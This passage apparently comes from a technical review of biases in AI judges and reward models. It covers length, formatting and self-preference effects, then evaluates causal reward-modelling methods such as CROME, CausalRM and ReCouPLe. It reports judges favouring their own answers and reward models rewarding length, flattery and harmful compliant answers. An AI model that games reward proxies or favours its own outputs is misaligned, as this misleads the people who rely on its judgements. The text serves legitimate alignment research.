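Some of the newest judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to clinical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for the question, the judge, the order and the model that wrote the answer. But completeness was one of the criteria, and a longer answer from the same model may well be more complete.

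Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found much smaller effects of formatting. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then made small edits and asked again. Three people checked whether each edit made the claim stronger. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
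| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Claim extended to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Hedge such as "may" removed | Yes | 21.0% |

The judges ignored surface features fairly well but also missed about two thirds of the changes in meaning. Ignoring surface features is therefore weak evidence that quality causes a judge's verdicts, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would ignore them completely. The task also differs from most preference labelling because these judges scored one claim on one narrow property. The judges in *Judging the Judges* compared whole responses, where formatting can decide a close comparison.

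Chen and colleagues had to drop their edits to length. They padded claims with phrases such as "as is often observed", but this added a new assertion. Even after they fixed this, the three people couldn't agree on whether more precise wording strengthened a claim.

They also showed that simple predictors using only surface features could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public data sets used to test judges. RewardBench overcorrected for the advantage of long responses in part of its data, so the shorter response was the right one in 59.7% of pairs. A judge's accuracy on such data may partly reflect surface features.

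### Do models prefer their own answers?

A judge may choose its own model's answer because that answer really is better. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best, the self-preference of model $j$ is

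$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

For example, if a model ranks its own answer third and the other seven judges rank it fifth on average, the model's self-preference is 2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

| Model | Self-preference, in places | Average rank from all judges | Own answer ranked above another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 | 89.5% |
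| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 6.99 | 18.8% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer above the others, but most other judges also rated that answer highly. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answer near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

Revealing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so the models weren't simply favouring a familiar name. Perhaps they favour a familiar style, which would be an effect of surface features. Or each model may write and judge answers by the same standard, in which case the judges disagree about quality itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers may also be justified in some cases. Doctors' ratings could help settle this, but their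 review was incomplete. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that used tasks with verifiable answers to separate harmful self-preference from a justified preference for better answers.

Self-preference matters for training data when the judge also wrote some of the responses. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote responses for UltraFeedback, and it then scored all the responses.

### Do criteria and reasoning help?

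Many developers give the judge written criteria or ask it to reason before its verdict. To test whether these instructions make quality the cause of the verdict, we can alter a surface feature and see whether this affects the verdict less with the instructions than without them. Wu's experiments with AI judges showed that we can't determine this from the judge's explanation.

When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria, self-preference changed little, from 1.22 places to 1.26. The rankings with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs, so the judges were mostly applying the same standard either way.

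*Judging the Judges* found that asking judges to score five criteria or analyze responses step by step increased the preference for padded responses in four of the five judges. One criterion was completeness, which may lead a judge to give credit for padding. Step-by-step analysis also improved agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, by 7.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt can make a judge agree with people more often while making it more sensitive to a surface feature, especially if those people are sensitive to it too.

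JudgmentBench shows how much criteria can change a verdict. Yang and colleagues gave the legal drafts to eight AI judges as well as to lawyers. When they compared drafts directly, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the one from the higher quality level 89.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 59.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. When they scored each draft using the experts' checklists, the higher-level draft scored better only 46.5% and 42.7% of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-5.4's average scores suggest why:

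| Draft | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent drafts met more criteria but also lost more points for faults such as irrelevant material. They were much longer, so they had more room for both. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent drafts higher on average than the intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37% with them. The criteria may have exposed real faults that a direct comparison overlooks, or they may have penalised long drafts for containing more of everything. Either way, using criteria didn't by itself make the scores a better measure of quality.

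*Tampered ML* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about judges' explanations. It asked AI judges to compare a research design with a version containing a planted flaw, showing each pair in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time, according to another AI judge. So the flaw probably helped cause those correct verdicts, which might otherwise look like lucky guesses. Order also affected the verdicts, perhaps by changing whether the judge noticed the flaw or how much weight the judge gave it. An explanation can therefore correctly name a quality attribute and leave out another cause of the same verdict.

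### Are AI labels better than human labels?

When a person's attention lapses, the resulting error can be random, which the labelling assumption allows. If an AI judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, all its errors depend on the texts, their order or the instructions. These errors may be unrelated to length or formatting, but asking the judge again won't average them out. If one judge labels a whole data set, any bias it has applies to every label, whereas opposite biases among human labellers partly cancel out. Using judges from several model families would help with self-preference, but not with a bias they all share.

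The best AI judges probably respond to correctness more reliably than hurried people do. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right response on JudgeBench about 96% of the time, while the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment slightly favoured long answers with major errors over short correct ones. The questions were different, so this isn't a direct comparison. But strong AI judges can work through a proof or a program that a crowdworker has no time to check.

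The older AI judges handled flattery worse than people did. However, the people in that experiment were judging replies to someone else's opinion. Users judging replies to their own opinions may be more like the AI judges, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic responses higher. We don't yet know how the newest AI judges respond to flattery.

Formatting influenced most of the older AI judges, probably more than it influences people, though the human evidence is inconsistent. The small effect that Chen and colleagues found may not apply to comparisons of whole responses.

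Length is the hardest surface feature to assess. Some older judges clearly favoured padding and others didn't, and the evidence for the newest ones is mostly correlational. In JudgmentBench, the higher-level draft was nearly always longer, so Claude Opus 4.8's score of 89.0% could reflect legal skill or a preference for length. Differences in word count, headings and other surface measures predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices better than they predicted the lawyers' choices (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.67), but they predicted GPT-5.4's less well (0.57). Repeating Yang and colleagues' length reversal with AI judges would be a better test and would cost little.

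## What happens to causal reward modelling when labels respond to surface features?

Surface features influence at least some labels from both people and AI judges, so we need to know how much causal methods depend on the assumption that quality causes the labels. CROME, Srivastava and colleagues' method, is the most useful case to study because the labels on most of its training pairs did not come from a person or an AI judge.

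### How CROME trains a reward model

CROME starts from the pairs in UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the oracle model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names five attributes, then lists five elements that raise or lower each one.

Next, the oracle improves the rejected response and worsens the preferred one, one attribute at a time, with instructions to leave everything else alone. For a prompt about the causes of global warming, one worsened version claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". Each rewrite forms a new pair with the response it came from, with the better version as the winner, so one original pair yields up to ten new ones. A language model checks that each rewrite changed only the intended attribute. In the global warming example, nine of the ten rewrites passed.

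CROME uses a different kind of pair to train the reward model to ignore surface features. It takes two responses to one prompt and attaches them to an unrelated prompt. For example, it places two summaries of a Renaissance comedy's themes under a question about serial cable standards. Neither summary answers the question, so CROME labels the pair a tie, however much they differ in length or style.

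CROME then filters the new pairs using an ordinary reward model trained only on the original labels. It discards a pair if this model's prediction is within 20 percentage points of the target, which is 100% for the better version of a response and 50% for a tie. The resulting training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so about five in seven pairs have labels that no labeller gave.

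The final reward model minimises a preference loss plus $\lambda$ times a tie loss:

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, winner minus loser in the first sum, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. The tie loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, where it is 0.69. It rises to 0.81 at a difference of 1 and to 1.13 at a difference of 2. The published formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward large differences between tied responses. This looks like a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the term as encouraging a difference near zero.

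### Results

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, the rival method that also adds pairs to the training data. RRM pairs a response to the prompt with a response to some other prompt and labels the relevant one as better, but it doesn't alter individual attributes. These are the accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google:

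| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise model | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, Bradley–Terry model | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| reWordBench, pairwise model | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| reWordBench, Bradley–Terry model | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback labels, pairwise model | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

The pairwise model reads both responses together and picks one, without scoring them separately. reWordBench changes the pairs from RewardBench in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos or irrelevant text.

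CROME's largest gains over RRM on RewardBench were in safety and reasoning. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, CROME scored highest overall (63.6%, against 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the ordinary model) but did worse than the ordinary model on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

CROME also predicted held-out UltraFeedback labels slightly less well than the ordinary model. We would expect this if surface features had influenced the labels and CROME had learned to ignore them. But it could also happen if the labelling assumption were true, because length can help an imperfect reward model predict which response is better.

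### The original labels still teach length

CROME adds new pairs but keeps the original ones. If labellers favoured length, those labels still teach the reward model to favour it.

Suppose the original data consist of pairs of equally correct answers that differ in length, labelled by the toy labeller who picks the longer one 73% of the time. We add an equal number of ties between a long and a short answer. If the reward model gives length the same weight $w$ in both kinds of pair, the loss is lowest where

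$$\sigma(w) = \frac{0.731 + 0.5}{2} = 0.616, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = 0.47.$$

This weight differs from both the labeller's weight of 1 and the weight of 0 that the answers' true worth would justify. Adding three ties for each original label lowers it to 0.23, and adding nine lowers it to 0.09. Even then, best-of-N selection will pick the longer of two equally good answers. A smaller weight helps only when the answers differ in quality, because a smaller advantage in quality can then outweigh length.

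The rewritten responses have a less obvious effect. Suppose the original data contain equal numbers of three kinds of pair: the correct answer is the longer one, the correct answer is the shorter one, or both answers are equally correct and differ in length. We then add one more batch of pairs, as large as each of these groups:

| Added pairs | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Length relative to correctness |
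|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct beats wrong, equal length | 2.48 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Correct and short beats wrong and long | 2.63 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Long ties with short, equally correct | 1.80 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Pairs of equal length raise the model's weight on correctness. They also raise its weight on length, because the toy labeller still chose long wrong answers over short correct ones 27% of the time, and fitting those choices then requires a larger weight on length. Srivastava and colleagues found that the two responses in their rewritten pairs usually have similar lengths, and they take this as a sign that the pairs don't reinforce a bias toward length. That seems right, but in this example such pairs also do little to remove an existing bias.

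CROME's filter should help. An ordinary reward model trained on the toy labels would give a correct answer an 88% chance of beating an equally long wrong one, but only a 73% chance if the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long. The filter would therefore discard the first pair and keep the second, which is more useful.

These calculations describe an invented labeller and are not published findings. The published experiments are consistent with some remaining preference for length, but don't prove it. Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model, then tested the language models on AlpacaEval. The model trained with CROME wrote responses only 4% shorter than those from the model trained with the ordinary reward model. It had a higher length-controlled win rate (59.9% against 52.4%), so the extra length may well have been useful.

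A similar problem may affect safety. Even with CROME, the share of harmful answers in best-of-N selection on harmful prompts rose from 32.2% with two candidates to 39.4% with 32. With the ordinary reward model, it rose from 32.8% to 42.1%. If the reward models' scores were unrelated to harm, this share would stay roughly constant, so both models seem to give higher scores to answers that comply. They may have learned this from the original labels.

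### Ties on unrelated questions

The calculation assumed that the reward model gives length the same weight for every prompt. It could instead learn to check whether a response is relevant. Let $\mathrm{rel}(Q,A)$ be 1 if the response addresses the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c$ and $n$ again be 1 for a correct and a long answer and 0 otherwise. Then the score

$$s(Q,A) = \mathrm{rel}(Q,A)\,(2c + n)$$

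gives two irrelevant responses the same score of 0, as the tie labels require. It also fits the toy labeller's choices between relevant answers perfectly, including the full weight of 1 on length. A language model can easily tell that a summary of a play doesn't answer a question about cables, so this solution should be easy to learn.

Srivastava and colleagues similarly write that if a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, it learns from the ties that these should be "rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant". But a model that has learned this will still reward bullet points in every answer that addresses the user's question.

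This objection is also reasoning rather than a published finding, but one of the paper's experiments is relevant to it. The researchers tried several kinds of tie and measured each version's advantage over RRM, in percentage points:

| Ties in the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Two responses to an unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| A response and its paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
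| The preferred response and the rejected one rewritten to match its content | +3.4 | +12.5 |

On reWordBench, which tests sensitivity to surface features more directly, training with ties on unrelated prompts did slightly worse than training without ties. Ties between two good answers to the actual prompt did best, and a reward model can't learn to score those answers equally by detecting irrelevance. On RewardBench, ties on unrelated prompts did best, perhaps because the model learned more about relevance from them.

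Srivastava and colleagues had good reason to prefer unrelated prompts, because swapping the prompt avoids rewriting the response. It is difficult to rewrite a response so that only its style changes, and a tie label is wrong if the content changes too.

### When the oracle shares the labeller's mistakes

The oracle is a language model, and it may favour the same surface features as the AI judge that labelled the data. It could also pick up the labeller's preferences directly, because CROME's instructions for listing the elements of each attribute show it which answer the labeller accepted and which it rejected.

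The global warming example shows how this could go wrong. The accepted answer opens with "Sure, here is a table", while the rejected one begins with the table. The oracle then listed a short introductory sentence as something that improves an answer's format and added one to the rejected answer. The new version passed the check. If the friendly opening was part of the reason for GPT-4's label, CROME would have turned that surface feature into a quality attribute and created a new pair to reward it. A sentence introducing a table may also be a small improvement, and we can't tell from a single example which explanation is right.

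The accepted answer also incorrectly states that clearing a forest makes land reflect less sunlight. Cleared land usually reflects more. GPT-4 preferred the answer anyway, and the oracle's notes on accuracy don't mention the mistake.

Using an oracle from a different company than the labeller may avoid some shared errors, but not those common to most language models. The reward model also scored lower on RewardBench with the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the oracle (85.2% instead of 87.8%).

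### What the theorem assumes

The 2025 version of the paper contains a theorem about why CROME should work. In it, Srivastava and colleagues give each response $k$ quality attributes and $\ell$ surface features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The true reward depends only on the quality attributes and on products of two of them:

$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i \neq j} \theta_{ij} C_i C_j,$$

with most of the coefficients equal to zero. The learned reward may also include surface features and their products. Each training example reverses one quality attribute, holds the others fixed, and gives the exact change in true reward. From all the sets of coefficients that fit $m$ such examples, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With high probability, the error in the coefficients is then at most

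$$c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true coefficients left over after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to $k$. If none are left over, the method recovers the true reward exactly. The number of surface features matters only through a logarithm, so a response could have thousands of them without making the problem much harder.

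The proof assumes that quality attributes do not affect surface features. Reversing a quality attribute then leaves every surface feature unchanged, so terms that contain only surface features cancel out of the comparison. The examples therefore provide no information about the separate effect of length. The method gives length a weight of zero because it keeps coefficients small.

CROME's actual training differs from this because it includes the original labels, which do provide information about length and may lead the model to give length a positive weight. It also has no rule that selects the smallest coefficients.

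The assumption about surface features is also doubtful. The paper's discussion allows quality attributes to change them. For example, making an answer clearer may change its length. Suppose every rewrite that makes an answer correct also makes it longer, and raises the true reward by 4. Correctness and length both go from $-1$ to $+1$, so each contributes twice its weight, and we can infer from the examples only that the two weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all fit and have the same sum of absolute values, so the method can't distinguish them.

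Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their theory was idealised. The 2026 version leaves out the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

### Can the tests detect the problem?

A reward model that shares a bias with its test will score well on that test. Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 32 responses, then had GPT-4 compare the choices. GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. But GPT-4 also produced the UltraFeedback ratings, so any persistent bias in GPT-4 could affect both the training and the test, and testing on more prompts wouldn't remove it.

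Some of RewardBench's own labels also depend on a view of what counts as a good answer. When a user describes spiralling into despair and asks for emotional support, the response labelled as better declines to help and suggests a professional. All three reward models scored a supportive answer higher, which the benchmark counts as an error, though many people would disagree.

The best evidence that CROME reduces the preference for length comes from the 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The ordinary model was right on 65.3% of them, RRM on 68.6% and CROME on 83.1%.

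These pairs make up 37% of the benchmark, so a gain of 18 points on them adds nearly 7 points overall, about as much as CROME's whole improvement over the ordinary model. The comparison is rough because the benchmark averages its categories separately. CROME may have gained little on the other pairs because the ordinary model was already right on most of them. But a reward model that had simply started to favour shorter answers would also gain mainly on these pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct response is longer would help distinguish the two explanations.

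GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions with known answers, provides a more independent test because neither GPT-4's preferences nor a labeller's affect whether a solution is correct. When the reward models selected from up to 16 solutions to each problem, CROME's selections were consistently more accurate.

### Can CROME correct faulty labels?

CROME has a good defence against several of these objections. Its causal graph requires only that the *true reward* depend on quality alone, so the labels can depend on other features too. If labellers favour length, an ordinary reward model would learn that bias, which makes a method that teaches the model to ignore length more useful.

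The new pairs can also be labelled correctly when the original label is wrong. Suppose a labeller preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. CROME makes a worse version of the wrong answer and labels it the loser against the original. It also makes a better version of the correct answer and labels it the winner against the original. The labeller's mistake stays in the data, but it doesn't make either new label wrong.

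It is also easier to spoil an answer than to judge one. A language model that can't identify which of two proofs is correct can still break a step in either, and will usually be right to label the broken version as worse. This may be why CROME's reward model did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the oracle that helped train it. When Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini directly as a judge on RewardBench, it scored 85.0%, about three points less than the reward model.

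This reply works best for mathematics, programming and factual questions, where the oracle can reliably change an answer's quality and a developer can check the change. The new pairs must include enough cases where the better answer lacks the surface feature, such as short correct answers that beat long wrong ones. They must also outweigh the original labels. A developer who believes the labellers were biased could give the original labels less weight, which would reduce the problem in the toy calculation.

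The reply is much weaker when people disagree about what makes an answer good. In the global warming example, the oracle selected conciseness as an attribute, so CROME produced a pair that labels the more concise answer as better. Someone who wants a fuller explanation may disagree with that label. A medical expert may want the technical terms that an oracle removes to make an answer clearer. In such cases, CROME partly replaces the labeller's standard of quality with the oracle's, so the reward model partly learns Gemini's standard for a good answer. A developer may have good reasons to prefer that standard.

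The choice of attributes matters. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's attributes with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and the use of active or passive voice, accuracy on RewardBench fell substantially. The oracle's attributes were therefore much better than these by the benchmark's standard, but the result also means that bad attributes from the oracle would substantially reduce accuracy.

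### Penalising a feature named in advance

Another approach is to decide in advance which feature the reward model should ignore. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts responses into bins by a feature such as length and adds a penalty whenever what the model learns about responses differs between bins. It measures the difference by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two probability distributions. If $P_m$ is the distribution in bin $m$, the penalty is proportional to

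$$\sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

This method doesn't need the labelling assumption. If the penalty is strong enough, it will remove the preference for length even if length did influence the labellers. The developer does have to be right that length should not matter, and has to identify every other feature that should not matter beforehand.

But the penalty can also remove reward for quality that correlates with length. In the earlier example of a model whose longer answers are usually better, 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones are correct. If a correct answer scores 2 points and a wrong one 0, the long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.4. A reward model that scored only correctness would be penalised for this difference of 1.2 points. It could equalise the averages by subtracting 1.2 points from every long answer, but it would then be biased against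 length.

ODIN, an older method that learns separate scores for quality and length, may illustrate the drawback. In the AlpacaEval experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, a language model trained with ODIN wrote responses about half as long as one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate was lower even after length control (41.5% against 52.4%). The judge was again a version of GPT-4, but the result suggests that some of the missing text was useful.

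### Learning the causal factors from the labels

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, doesn't require a list of features. It splits the language model's internal representation $h$ of a prompt and response into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$. Only the causal part can affect the score $r$, and training tries to maximise

$$I(z^c; r) - \lambda\, I(h; z^c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice, the first term rewards the causal part for predicting the labels, and the second discourages it from keeping anything else. Meanwhile, an adversarial network tries to predict the labels from the non-causal part, and training removes whatever allows it to succeed.

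In CausalRM, "causal" means useful for predicting the labels. If the toy labeller produced the labels, length would help to predict them even after accounting for correctness, so the causal part would keep information about length. The adversarial network would make this more likely, because it would remove that information from the non-causal part. CausalRM therefore depends much more heavily on the labelling assumption than CROME does. It adds no new pairs that could counteract a labeller's bias, and it uses no outside judgement of which features matter.

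Yang and colleagues report that their reward models were less sensitive to length and sycophancy than standard ones. This could be because limiting the information in the causal part tends to make the model discard features that add little to its predictions. The limit would keep the model from learning a weak bias in the labels, but probably not a strong one.

### Using the labeller's reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that trains reward models on preference labels with reasons attached. Labellers compare trajectories, which are records of what an agent such as a robot did, and give reasons such as "avoids collisions". ReCouPLe represents each reason as a direction in an embedding space and trains the reward model to give more weight to features along that direction than to others.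 When misleading correlations in the training data changed, its reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

The method assumes that the stated reason identifies what mattered to the labeller. This is plausible for collisions, which a labeller can see and a researcher can check, but less so for long written answers, where labellers may cite accuracy even though length affected which answer seemed accurate.

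In that case, the reason may still correctly describe what the labeller *wants*, and a reward model that followed that reason could be better than the labels. But ReCouPLe also has to fit the labels. If a labeller chose a long wrong answer and gave accuracy as the reason, the reward model has to score that answer higher on accuracy, and it may learn to treat length as a sign of accuracy.
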